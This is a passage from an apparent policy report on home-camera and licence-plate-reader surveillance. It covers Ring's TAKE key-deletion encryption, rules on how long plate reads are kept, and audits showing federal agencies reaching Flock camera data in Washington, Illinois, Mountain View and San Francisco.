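Once the first key is 24 hours old, the enclave computes s₂ and writes it over s₁. It can still compute s₃ and later secrets, but it can't recover s₁ from s₂. The enclave repeats this step as each key reaches 24 hours, and the database that holds the secrets has no backups. If a deletion runs late, the enclave should still refuse to release a key from outside the permitted period.

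The owner's devices keep their keys. When the owner plays a week-old clip, the app sends Ring the key it needs to adapt the video to the connection, and Ring discards the key afterward. According to the white paper, Ring's servers can't request a key; the app sends one only when the owner does something that requires it. If the owner is browsing a longer stretch of video, the app may send an hourly or daily key. While Ring has a daily key, it can decrypt all 288 of that day's five-minute periods.

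Older cameras can't encrypt video in this way. Ring encrypts their recordings when they arrive in its cloud, using keys that the enclave manages. Ring describes the result as the same, which is fair once a clip has been encrypted. But owners have to trust Ring's servers to encrypt the video on arrival, and these cameras can't use end-to-end encryption.

### One clip, four designs

Suppose a doorbell records a courier at 6.02 on Monday evening, with a neighbour walking a dog in the background. The householder keeps recordings for 60 days, has turned on Familiar Faces and has never changed the Search Party setting. The camera is new enough to encrypt its own video. The table shows who can view the clip as it ages and what can scan it.

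| Age of clip | Company-readable cloud | TAKE | End-to-end encryption | Recognition at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Owner and Ring can view it; any cloud feature can scan it | Owner can view it; Ring's active features can decrypt and scan it | Only the owner can view it; no cloud feature can scan it | Owner can view it; the camera or hub can scan it |
| 23 hours | Owner and Ring; any cloud feature | Owner; Ring's active features | Owner; no cloud feature | Owner; the camera or hub |
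| Two days | Owner and Ring; any cloud feature | Owner; a cloud feature only if the owner's app sends the key | Owner; no cloud feature | Owner; the camera or hub |
| A month | Owner and Ring; any cloud feature | Owner; a cloud feature only if the owner's app sends the key | Owner; no cloud feature | Owner and the hub, if the hub still has the clip |

"Owner" includes anyone the owner shares the camera with. Under TAKE, those people can open only recordings made after they accepted the invitation.

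TAKE starts to matter on Tuesday evening, when the key to Monday's clip becomes more than 24 hours old. If the neighbour's dog disappears on Wednesday, a search that depends on Ring's copy of the keys can't include Monday's clip. For the same reason, an employee couldn't browse the courier's visits over the past month.

Police are in a similar position. Once Ring has deleted the key, it can give them only account details and an encrypted file. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the file would be encrypted. Investigators could still ask the owner for a readable copy. In a case like the Guthrie abduction, where the owner was the victim, they would need to reach Ring within a day or find a relative whose phone had access.

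The scheme also shortens the delay that worried Mozilla. If the householder deletes Monday's clip an hour after recording it, the file may remain on Ring's servers for another 72 hours, but Ring's key should last for at most 23 of those hours.

By the end of the month, Ring may be unable to read the clip even though information taken from it remains. Familiar Faces could have made a template of the courier's face within the first minute, and a named face stays on file until the householder removes it. Other features turn video into written descriptions or make it searchable. The white paper sets a 24-hour limit for video keys but none for the descriptions, search records and templates made from the video. A regulator should ask for those time limits too, because someone can search a written description of the courier without opening the clip.

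Folgner (2026) notes in *Ring TAKE encryption* that TAKE also doesn't cover anything the owner sends through a link, posts on Neighbors or donates to Ring as sample footage. If the householder posts Monday's clip on Neighbors, deleting the key on Tuesday doesn't protect the courier.

### What Ring can look for in the first 24 hours

TAKE limits how long Ring can read a video, but Ring still decides what its features look for during that time. Ring could add a search for people to its cloud software without changing the key scheme, because the enclave would supply keys to the new feature as it does to the existing ones.

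In a hypothetical case, a camera records 20 clips a day and its owner keeps them for 60 days. If the company launches a person finder overnight and can read the whole archive, it can search 1,200 clips on the first morning. TAKE's time limit reduces that to 20. Over the next 30 days, however, the person finder can scan all 600 new clips under either design.

TAKE is therefore a good control on searching old video. Unless owners hand over their keys, it prevents a new feature from gathering evidence from months of stored video about people who walked by before the feature existed. It does little to protect people who walk by after the feature is introduced.

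Ring promises to use its keys only for "features active on your account", but some features, such as Search Party, are on by default, so its software can use the keys for features the owner may not have chosen. The Mozilla Foundation also found that registering a new camera enrols the customer in a 30-day trial of Ring's AI subscription, so footage starts going to Ring for processing before the customer has decided whether to pay for the subscription.

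Ring has made some narrower promises about recognition. It told EFF in 2025 that it did not use biometric data from Familiar Faces to train its models. It also said it lacked the technical ability to list every camera that had detected a particular person, even if police compelled it to. These answers matter because of the FTC case, but they describe the company's policy and software at that time, and TAKE does not make either permanent.

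An owner can check part of the scheme in the app, where an activity log records which devices joined or left a camera's group and when the owner switched end-to-end encryption on or off. Because the log is part of the group's encrypted state, nobody can alter it without the other members detecting the change. It doesn't record which feature examined which clip. Ring says it keeps an internal log of each release of keys from the enclave, so it could publish the number of releases for each feature. A sudden rise in releases, or the appearance of a new feature, would be an early sign of function creep.

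### Does Search Party run under TAKE?

It probably does, but Ring has not made this clear. The white paper lists Smart Alerts, Video Search and video descriptions as features that may use the keys, but doesn't mention Search Party. Ring's help page for Search Party doesn't mention TAKE or end-to-end encryption.

Search Party seems likely to work with TAKE. Ring says that TAKE preserves its full set of features, and Search Party comes on automatically for devices that save recordings to the cloud, which suggests that the search happens there. But Ring warns that some features will become compatible only as the rollout proceeds, so early users might not have Search Party.

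A stranger's request may cause Ring to decrypt video from every participating camera nearby. A councillor or regulator could ask Ring whether the enclave releases keys for a search the camera's owner did not start, and how far back that search can go.

### The rollout and the experts' verdicts

Ring began rolling out TAKE to customers in September 2026. The company said it would do so in phases and make TAKE the default worldwide once the rollout was complete, but gave no completion date. As of early December, there was no public figure for how many customers had it. Existing owners keep their current setting until Ring invites them to enrol, so someone who bought a doorbell last year may still have storage the company can read and see no difference in the app.

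Enrolling also doesn't protect earlier recordings, which stay under the encryption scheme in force when the camera made them. Ring lets customers keep video for up to 180 days, so if someone joined TAKE on 1 December, the company might still be able to read their older footage until the end of May. An owner who doesn't want to wait can delete the old recordings.

Campaigners who have fought Ring for years disagree about how much it has conceded. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page urging people to turn off their cameras, calls TAKE "a big security improvement" and a victory for the company's critics. It still objects to the 24-hour period when police can request readable footage and intruders or employees might reach it. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for EFF in *Cold TAKE*, accept that the scheme "might technically add a speed bump" but consider it far short of the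 privacy people should demand from a doorbell.

If the scheme works as described, an employee can't open a week-old video without the owner's app, even if a manager tells them to, so calling the scheme a "speed bump" seems too harsh for that video. The term is reasonable for an hour-old video, and recognition features mostly process new video.

Folgner notes that the white paper contains no independent audit to show that TAKE works as described. Outsiders can study the messaging standard, which is public, but Ring built the enclave service, the deletion process and the apps on top of it. An auditor would need to examine the running software, including the services that receive keys from the enclave. Until someone does, TAKE deserves more trust than a privacy policy but less than a system that has been independently tested.

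### The price of end-to-end encryption

Turning on end-to-end encryption removes the cloud member from the camera's group. The remaining members move to new keys that Ring has never had, so Ring has no copies to delete later. If the owner switches back to TAKE, Ring receives keys only for new recordings and still cannot decrypt those made under end-to-end encryption.

End-to-end encryption is the only Ring option that prevents the company's servers from scanning new video. When Ring introduced the first version in 2021, EFF also wanted it because police would have to bring a warrant to the camera's owner instead of getting the video from Amazon without the owner knowing. EFF noted that police could still get evidence this way.

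Owners who turn on Ring's end-to-end encryption lose Video Search, video descriptions, cloud-based alerts and the ability to share a camera with another person's account. Live viewing, playback and continuous recording still work. A couple with separate Ring accounts would therefore have to decide whether blocking Ring's access to their video is worth one of them losing access through their own account.

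The older version disabled more functions. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists over 20, including person detection, Familiar Faces and continuous recording. That version also disabled the regular snapshots that owners need to send Watch Duty pictures of a wildfire. Search Party isn't on the list, so that page also leaves unclear whether encryption stops it. If the search runs in Ring's cloud, encryption should stop it, since Ring would have no key.

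Encryption can also make a recording less useful as evidence. Ring attaches a digital seal to downloaded videos so that others can check whether anyone has altered them. TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted recordings come back as "not verified". An owner may have to explain to an insurer that this doesn't mean the recording is fake.

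Owners also risk losing access to their own videos. Ring generates a twelve-word recovery phrase and keeps no copy. Owners can also regain access through phones, cloud backups and passkeys, but if every method fails, nobody can open the recordings. TAKE carries the same risk once Ring has deleted its keys, though it adds a recovery key stored on the camera, which the owner can use by standing nearby with a phone.

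The Mozilla Foundation could not establish whether Ring's end-to-end keys ever reached the company's servers, and Ring did not answer its questions. The white paper now explains that Ring stores a backup of the owner's key material but can't open it, because it is locked with the owner's recovery key. This arrangement is reasonable, but it needs an audit.

EFF wants Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default. That would do far more than TAKE to prevent new cloud searches, and it would protect the courier without the courier having to do anything. But it would also disable features that many customers bought the camera for, and older models couldn't use it. Leaving encryption optional is a weaker protection, because people tend to keep default settings and owners who change this one lose those features. A fairer choice would let owners keep their video encrypted and still get basic recognition,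 which would have to run in the home.

### Recognition on the camera or a home hub

A camera's images are readable until they are encrypted, so the camera can analyse them before anything leaves the house. In Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, a home hub such as an Apple TV checks clips for people, animals and vehicles, then encrypts them before uploading them. Consumer Reports lists cameras that store recordings locally, without needing a company's cloud.

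These designs avoid much of the trade-off between features and privacy. The owner can get an alert that a friend is at the door while the company holds neither the video nor the face template. The recognition may be less capable, because a small processor at home can't run the largest models. A burglar who steals the hub may also take the recordings with it.

"Local" can mean several arrangements, however. Google's newer Nest cameras keep face data on the device, but that alone doesn't establish who can read the video. A buyer needs to know separately where the company keeps recordings, face templates and the preview pictures sent with alerts.

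Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, showed why the preview pictures matter. It had advertised that footage from its cameras stayed at home. In November 2022 the security consultant Paul Moore found that his Eufy doorbell was sending still images of visitors, including their faces, to the company's cloud, although he had not signed up for cloud storage. Eufy said it used the images for notifications on the owner's phone and promised to explain this more clearly. Reporters at The Verge then found they could watch live video from Eufy cameras without the encryption the company had advertised, and Anker admitted in early 2023 that the cameras had not always encrypted video end to end.

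The notification pictures left the house for an ordinary purpose, and the long-term recordings may well have stayed at home as promised. But a face recognition system needs only one good picture of each visitor, so for someone worried about recognition, the notification pictures mattered most, even though they were a small part of what the cameras captured.

An owner can test where recognition runs by disconnecting the home's internet and checking whether the camera still recognises a familiar person. If it does, the recognition runs locally. The test can't show what the camera uploads once it is back online. To find that out, someone like Moore has to examine the traffic. The result may also change later, because the maker of any camera that updates automatically can change where its recognition runs. Mozilla Foundation notes that Ring's doorbells install new firmware this way.

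Function creep can happen even when all recognition runs on the cameras themselves. Suppose a company sends a missing dog's template to 200 cameras, each compares it with what it has seen, and three report a match, all without the company viewing any video. If the company then sends the template of a person's face, the same cameras can find that person. End-to-end encryption of the recordings won't prevent this, because the search needs only each camera's location and whether it found a match.

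No company is known to run such a search for people on home cameras. But a product manager who moves recognition into the home should also decide who may choose what the cameras look for. The safest rule is to allow only each camera's owner to choose. A network that wants to help find lost dogs could make an exception for dogs, ask each owner to accept it, and require owners' agreement again before the cameras look for any other kind of target.

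## Setting how long records are kept

Unlike a rule about purposes, a deletion rule doesn't have to anticipate what people might do with a network, because a search can return only the records that still exist. If a town erases a plate read in March, nobody can use it in April, whether for a school-residency check or for something the council never imagined. A later council can keep future reads longer, but it can't bring back the deleted ones. Ring's deletion of video keys protects old recordings in much the same way.

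In the Texas abortion case, the wider of the sergeant's two searches went back a month. If every camera had kept its reads for only 21 days, his search would have missed nearly a third of that month. With a three-minute limit, he would have had almost nothing to search.

### What deletion leaves in place

Deleting records does not affect live alerts, because the software compares each plate with the hot list as the car passes. A town could erase every read within minutes and still alert ICE whenever a car on the "Immigration Violator" list went by. Anyone who saves those alerts builds a record of the car's movements from the day its plate was added to the list.

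Erasing a record also leaves behind any copy of a search result that an officer has saved to a case file or sent to another agency. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* partly deals with this by requiring any agency that receives reads to follow the same deletion rule. But it also requires agencies to keep their search logs for two years, and it defines a log as including both "queries and responses". Depending on how a vendor builds the log, some search results could outlast the reads by 23 months. Virginia's limit also exempts private systems that serve purposes other than criminal justice, such as a repossession company's database.

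A state's deletion rule doesn't bind camera owners in other states. Vermont adopted strict rules on plate data more than a decade ago, before national camera networks existed. Rose (2026), in *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance*, reported that Vermont police had run more than 100 plate searches since 2023 using cameras in other states. The rules those cameras' owners followed determined how far back police could search.

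### From three minutes to five years

American limits range from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, according to the Royal Examiner, a Virginian newspaper. To see what that range means in practice, take a network of 100 cameras that each make 5,000 reads a day. Once the network has been running for longer than its retention period, the number of reads in storage is

100 × 5,000 × days kept

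Three minutes is 1/480 of a day, so a three-minute limit leaves about 1,040 reads in storage at any moment. The last column of the table shows how many stored reads there would be for one driver who passes a camera four times a day.

| Where | Retention period | Reads in storage | Reads of one driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | About 1,040 | Usually none |
| Washington and Virginia | 21 days | 10.5 million | 84 |
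| Netherlands | 28 days | 14 million | 112 |
| Flock's usual setting | 30 days | 15 million | 120 |
| Britain | About a year | 182.5 million | 1,460 |
| Alabama | 5 years | 912.5 million | 7,300 |

Shortening the retention period from 30 days to 21 removes 30% of the stored reads, and shortening it from 21 days to three minutes removes 99.99% of the rest. Three weeks of reads can still reveal a driver's habits. They include three Sundays, so they could show where the driver worships, and they would easily show where the car spends the night, which was all that Buford's school officers wanted to know. A 21-day limit therefore does much more to stop someone from reconstructing a driver's past year than to prevent the everyday kinds of creep.

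Who can change a retention limit also matters. Flock's 30-day limit is a company setting that a customer can vary by contract, and Britain's one-year limit comes from national police standards, not from an act of Parliament. The Dutch, Virginia, Washington and New Hampshire limits are set in legislation, so lengthening them requires a legislative vote.

### The exceptions

The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* lets police keep a plate read for no more than three minutes unless it triggered an alert that led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or that identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. In those cases, police may keep the data on that plate until the courts have finished with the case. A hit alone isn't enough, so the limit is stricter than the usual summary, "three minutes unless there is a hit".

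The state also restricts the technology itself. Its legislature, the General Court, defines a plate reader in *Number Plate Scanning Device* as a device mounted on a vehicle and attended by an officer, so the 100 roadside cameras in the example would not fit the definition. Ebrahimi (2026) reported in *A crowdsourced map flagged Flock cameras in the Upper Valley* that when a crowdsourced map showed Flock cameras in Hanover, the town manager replied that the town had none and that state law strictly limited their use.

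Virginia lets police keep reads that belong to an ongoing investigation, prosecution or civil action until the matter and any appeals end, which could take decades in a murder case. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) has a similar exception for evidence. It also lets transport agencies keep reads for 30 days for traffic studies and six months for enforcing rules on commercial vehicles. Parking agencies must delete theirs within 12 hours of the end of a case.

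These exceptions are reasonable, but they mean an agency with a 21-day limit can keep some reads for longer. A councillor should ask how many reads are older than the limit and which exception covers them.

### How few reads concern a wanted vehicle

Nearly all stored reads are of vehicles that nobody was looking for. In 2020 California's state auditor reported that Los Angeles police had accumulated 320 million plate images, of which about 400,000, or one in 800, had matched a hot list when the camera took them. At the same rate, the 15 million reads in the 30-day example would include roughly 19,000 hits.

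Many hits are also trivial. The ACLU's 2013 report *You Are Being Tracked* examined figures from Maryland, where about one read in 500 produced a hit. Almost all of those hits were for a suspended registration or a missed emissions test. Only 47 reads per million were possibly linked to something more serious, such as a stolen car or a wanted person.

Misreading can greatly inflate a hit rate, as it did in Bavaria. The state's system made about eight million reads a month in 2011, according to figures from a German court case, and produced 40,000 to 50,000 initial alerts. Officers compared the pictures with the list and found that only 500 to 600 of these alerts were genuine, or about 70 per million reads.

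These rates come from different lists and different years, so the agreement between Maryland and Bavaria may be a coincidence. They also measure only the value of live alerts. The grey Nissan in the Brown University case was not on any hot list when the cameras recorded it, but those reads turned out to be valuable. A low hit rate is a good reason to ask why an agency keeps the other 99.9% of reads, but it doesn't prove that they are useless.

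Better figures should come from Washington, where agencies will have to publish yearly totals of reads and alerts. The first reports are due by December 2027.

### Germany: deletion is not a complete answer

The Bavarian State Government reports that about 8.5 million vehicles a month pass its plate readers and that the equipment immediately and irretrievably erases the great majority of the plates. The American network in the example makes 15 million reads a month and, under a 30-day rule, still has all of them at the end of the month.

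In *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* (2008), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court initially held that an automated plate check did not engage the right to control one's personal information, as long as police made the comparison at once and deleted the plate immediately and without trace.

A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria then challenged Bavaria's plate readers. He lost in the lower courts but won in part at the Federal Constitutional Court in December 2018. In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the court departed from its earlier ruling and held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver it records, even if there is no match and the data is deleted immediately.

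Anyone on the road can see a number plate, but the state can use it to look up the owner's name and address, so the court treats a read as personal data. Collecting the plate and comparing it with a list are in principle two separate interferences, because collection makes the comparison possible. The court allows an exception for data that equipment picks up only for technical reasons, that the authorities have no interest in, and that they delete at once and anonymously. A plate check doesn't qualify, because police want to check every passing car to find the few they are looking for. The judges added that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without the state registering them at will or making them show that they have done nothing wrong.

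The ruling allows police to use plate readers only to protect interests of considerable weight. Police must compare plates only with the parts of their database that suit the purpose of the check, and must document the grounds for each use. Bavaria had until the end of 2019 to amend its law.

*Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), a comment on the decision, found that the new view of non-matches had little effect. That seems right for drivers whose plates don't match, since the police still check and erase them. The ruling matters more for function creep, which deletion alone doesn't prevent. A German police force that adds a new category of people to its hot list can't defend the change by pointing out that it deletes everyone else's records.

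### How old are the reads that help?

The first draft of Washington's law set a limit of 72 hours. After hearing from the police, legislators changed it to 21 days, according to Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data*. "Investigations don't work on a three-day timeline," Redmond police chief Darrell Lowe told a public hearing.

He has a point, because a family may not discover a burglary until they return from a two-week holiday, and a witness may come forward late. In the Brown University case, the 14 reads of the Nissan went back to the start of December, and police found the suspect on the 18th. A 72-hour limit would have erased the earliest reads, but a 21-day limit would have kept them all. The case therefore doesn't show a need to keep records for a month or a year.

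Supporters of shorter retention reply that most of the value may lie in recent plate reads. A stolen car is easiest to recover in the first few days, and a detective who wants to know which cars passed a shop usually asks soon after the robbery. Neither side seems to have figures, and there is no well-known published count of how old plate reads were when they were used to solve cases. California's auditor found that the four agencies it examined had not based their retention periods on how useful the images had been to investigators.

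A simple model shows why the missing figure matters. If usefulness declines exponentially with age and useful reads are m days old on average, deleting reads after T days loses a share e^(−T/m) of the useful ones.

| Average age of useful reads | Lost with a 3-day limit | Lost with a 21-day limit | Lost with a 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 55% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 90% | 50% | 37% |

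If the average is five days, Lowe is right about three days, and almost nobody would notice the difference between a 21-day limit and a 30-day one. If the average is 30 days, the police lose half of their useful reads under a 21-day limit. The real distribution may be quite different, particularly for murder and fraud, which can take months to be discovered.

A police department could determine how long reads stay useful in its own area by noting, in each case where a read helped, how old the read was. It would also have to count searches for reads it had already deleted, because a department that keeps reads for 30 days can't tell whether a 60-day-old read would have helped.

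Police can also preserve reads before they expire. After a shooting, a detective could save an hour of reads from the four nearest cameras and let the rest expire on time. At average traffic, that would be about 830 records. This answers much of the complaint about slow investigations, though it doesn't help with crimes that nobody has reported yet. Most of the 830 records would belong to bystanders, so the detective should have to delete them when the case closes.

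### Have short limits lasted?

New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping plate-reader records has held for ten years. The state banned plate readers almost completely in 2007 (New Hampshire General Court, *Use of Automated Number Plate Scanning Devices Prohibited*, 2009), then allowed them in 2016 with the three-minute limit. In 2024, three senators proposed extending the limit to 180 days (New Hampshire General Court, *SB428*, 2024). A committee voted 5–0 to send the bill for further study instead, and the Senate agreed.

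The three-minute limit was also due to expire with the rest of the section's rules, which the legislature had scheduled for repeal on 1 January 2027. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026) cancelled the repeal. The bill passed its committees 15–0 and 5–0, and the governor signed it on 28 May 2026.

The limit may have lasted partly because the state has so few plate readers. Police who have never had an archive have no solved cases to cite in defense of one, so they are less likely to fight a limit than a department that has relied on 30 days of reads for years.

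Washington's bill was changed to allow longer retention before it passed. One limit rose from 72 hours to 21 days. The deadline for deleting reads from commercial-vehicle enforcement rose from four hours, in the version Axios described in February 2026, to six months in the enacted text. Virginia's legislators chose a shorter limit than one they had earlier considered. *Lawmakers consider limiting storage of license plate reader data to 30 days*, published by News From The States, describes the earlier proposal, but the law they passed in 2025 set 21 days. That limit was still in the code in September 2026, but neither state's rule is old enough to have faced much pressure.

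### Checking that the reads are gone

The best evidence on whether agencies follow a deletion rule comes from Virginia, where the State Crime Commission surveys them. *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) reports that seven agencies said in the 2026 survey that they kept plate reads for more than 21 days, down from 33 the year before. The improvement is probably real, because nearly all agencies with readers responded in 2026, compared with 70% in 2025, and more responses should have revealed more violations. But an agency may not know that its settings are wrong, or may not want to admit it, and the commission's staff could not determine whether agencies complied with every part of the law.

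Before Virginia approves a system, the vendor must certify that the system can destroy reads after 21 days so that neither the company nor the police can recover them. The certification doesn't show that anyone has set the system to do this. Virginia agencies must also audit themselves at least every 30 days. Washington requires a yearly internal audit that covers deletion, with published results. New Hampshire's attorney general may inspect any reader or server and ask a court to ban an agency that repeatedly breaks the rules.

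Penalties for keeping reads too long vary by state. In Washington, deliberately keeping them past the limit is a crime. Virginia's criminal penalty covers improper searches and sharing but not late deletion. The fines that its crime commission proposed in November 2026 are for each record shared, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026). Both states bar courts from using evidence that police obtained by breaking certain parts of the plate-reader law, but the retention limit is not one of those parts in either state. A prosecutor might therefore still be able to use a read that police should have deleted months earlier.

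An outside auditor could check deletion without looking at any plates by asking the vendor how many reads it holds for each date. With a 21-day limit, the count for any earlier date should fall to the few reads that belong to open cases. The auditor could also check the total. An agency that makes 182.5 million reads a year should have about 10.5 million in storage. If it has 40 million, either deletion has failed or someone is using the exceptions very freely. The counts don't include copies that officers have already exported, which an auditor would have to trace through the download records.

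## Deciding who can search or obtain footage

For as long as a read exists, its effect depends on who can reach it. Towns usually control this with a list of approved agencies, but such a list covers only one of the five routes by which an outsider can get at camera data:

- Direct sharing: the cameras' owner lets a particular agency search them.
- Network search: the owner opens the cameras to every participating agency within a certain distance, across the state or across the country.
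- Search on another's behalf: an authorised officer searches for an agency that has no access and passes on the result.
- Borrowed login: an outsider uses an authorised officer's account, with or without the officer's knowledge.
- Demand on the company: police go past the owner and ask the firm that stores the data.

Direct sharing and network search appear in a system's settings, so an administrator can switch them off. A search run for someone else looks like any other search by an approved officer, unless that officer writes down who asked for it. A borrowed login is harder still to spot, because the audit log records the account holder's name rather than the name of the person who searched. Requiring a code from the account holder's phone at each login would stop most borrowing without the holder's knowledge, but an officer who wants to help can still share the code.

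### What the Washington records revealed

The most detailed evidence on these routes comes from Washington State, where a law called Keep Washington Working bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025 researchers sent public-records requests to 48 agencies that used Flock. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, draws on the records 35 jurisdictions had supplied by that October.

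The researchers asked for three Flock documents. The sharing report lists the agencies that a department shares with directly and those that share directly with it. The organisation audit lists searches by the department's own officers, and the network audit lists outsiders' searches of the department's cameras. An agency that appears in the network audit but not in the sharing report has searched the department's cameras by some route other than direct sharing.

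At least eight agencies shared directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, including the Benton County sheriff's office and the police in Yakima, Auburn and Lakewood. Flock said the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had sent requests to many departments and that many had accepted.

Border Patrol searches appeared in the network audits of at least ten other police departments between May and August 2025, although those departments had not listed the agency as a partner. Some of the stated reasons suggested criminal cases, such as drug trafficking. Others were "immigration", "targeting" or just the Border Patrol's initials.

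The researchers call this "back door" access, but they could not establish who had allowed it. Flock may have let the Border Patrol into its whole network, or the departments may have ticked the single box that turns on national search without realising that it admitted federal agents. The records did not show whether the departments had ticked it. In either case, the departments' own lists of who could search their cameras were wrong.

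Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia showed no sign of searches by the Border Patrol or of immigration searches by other police. The researchers suggest this is because the three agencies shared only within Washington, but their own table only partly supports that explanation. Kittitas County's sharing report included out-of-state agencies, and its clean record covers only one month. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state agencies, yet the Border Patrol searched both.

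Washington's own police less often ran searches on another's behalf, at least among the searches that officers labelled. On 23 May 2025 someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches with "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and later appeared in the audits of at least ten other Washington agencies. None of the ten had to approve them. The study also cites a local blog, DivestSPD, which reported that federal agents had emailed police mailing lists that June to ask for plate searches, and that officers from several departments obliged.

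Five cities refused to release their network audits, arguing that a report nobody at the agency had reviewed was not a public record. Whether or not that argument is legally sound, it suggests that none of the five had checked who was searching its cameras.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois already banned the use of plate data to investigate immigration status or out-of-state abortion cases. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit in June 2025 because the Texas sergeant's search had reached Illinois cameras, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. His staff sampled 12 local police agencies. On 25 August he announced that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois cameras, and Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reports that he ordered the company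 to shut off that access.

A sample of 12 can establish that the access existed but gives little indication of how many Illinois towns it affected. The finding about the cause is more useful. Giannoulias's office, quoted in *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), said that Flock lacked proper safeguards for sharing and that its leaders had not known about the company's own pilot programme with CBP. A town that had asked Flock's management about federal access could therefore have received a sincere but wrong answer.

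Flock conceded part of this the same day. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, aimed at human trafficking and fentanyl. He said that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had not built separate permissions for federal users. Flock had paused the pilots the week before, and would now label federal agencies as federal and keep them out of statewide and national searches. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, reported that the company still rejected Giannoulias's conclusion that it had broken the law.

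Changing supplier might not have helped. Within weeks Giannoulias found that police in Forest Park had shared plate data with CBP through a system made by Motorola Solutions, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

### Is sharing a local decision?

Flock responds to complaints about sharing by saying that the choice belongs to its customers. "It is a local decision," Langley said in June 2025. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) adds that customers can see every sharing relationship, that the system has no back door, and that Flock cannot override an agency that refuses to work with a federal body.

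A good argument for this position is that cooperation with ICE is lawful in some states and unlawful in others, so a camera company that decided the matter for everyone would be making public policy without a vote. The eight Washington agencies that listed the Border Patrol had apparently made their own choice, even if it conflicted with state law.

Local limits on sharing work only if the software enforces them. Mountain View, California, had worked with Flock to design a system that would block sharing outside the state and require the police chief or a deputy to approve every agency. On 30 January 2026, the city announced that both limits had failed. According to City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock had turned on nationwide search for the city's first camera from August to November 2024 without telling the police.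 Several federal agencies searched that camera's data, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Until 5 January 2026, a statewide setting had also given unapproved Californian agencies access to 29 of the city's 30 cameras.

The Mountain View police department had been auditing its system, but mainly for searches by its own officers, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). The department found the nationwide setting during a deeper review, prompted partly by the newspaper's records request. The chief said he no longer had confidence in Flock, and Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) reports that police turned off the cameras.

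Even a setting that works hands part of the decision to somebody else, because each approved agency can search for its friends. Suppose each has a 1% chance in a given year of running a search for an agency the town wanted to keep out, and that they act independently. With n approved agencies, the chance of at least one such search is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 10% with ten agencies, 60% with 90 and more than 99% with 600. The 1% is invented, but any small risk per agency adds up in the same way as the number of agencies grows. A town that approves every agency in its state is in effect no longer choosing who gets access, so it is much safer to approve a short list of neighbours that often work on the same cases.

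### Which routes the new controls close

Since August 2025, Flock has relied on three main software controls. It excludes federal users from network searches. It also filters out searches whose stated reason is a banned subject, such as immigration enforcement or reproductive care; this filter is automatic where state law bans the use and optional elsewhere. In states such as California and Virginia, it applies settings meant to keep out federal and out-of-state agencies. The table compares the three controls on the five routes.

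| Route | Federal users excluded from network search | Filter on search reasons | State-specific settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing with a federal agency | Open if the owner approves it | Open unless the searcher states a banned reason | Closed where state law bans it |
| Network search by a federal agency | Closed | Open unless the searcher states a banned reason | Closed where state law bans it |
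| Search on another's behalf | Open | Open unless the searcher states a banned reason | Open to officers inside the state |
| Borrowed login | Open | Open unless the searcher states a banned reason | Open if the account belongs to someone inside the state |
| Demand on the company | Open | Open | Open |

"Closed" is accurate only if the setting works, and it did not work in Mountain View. The last row applies to plate readers as well as doorbells, because Flock Safety's promise not to share data has an exception for disclosures required by law.

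The San Francisco case tested all three controls. In 2025 reporters found that the city's police had given agencies outside California direct access to its license plate data, which EFF said directly violated state law. Those agencies had run about 1.6 million searches, many of which were presumably nationwide searches covering thousands of networks, including San Francisco's.

In June 2026 the city's police chief, Derrick Lew, disclosed that an audit had found searches requested by federal and out-of-state agencies, according to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission's *June 17, 2026 Regular Meeting* (2026). The searches came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, an in-state body that the police had authorised to search. Analysts at a second body, the Western States Information Network, had run them, apparently without knowing that California law forbids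 such sharing. San Francisco cut off both organisations' access.

KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports about 300 searches, each of which also reached more than 500 other agencies, so other Californian towns probably had the same searches in their own logs. Flock replied that no federal agency had directly accessed the cameras, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026).

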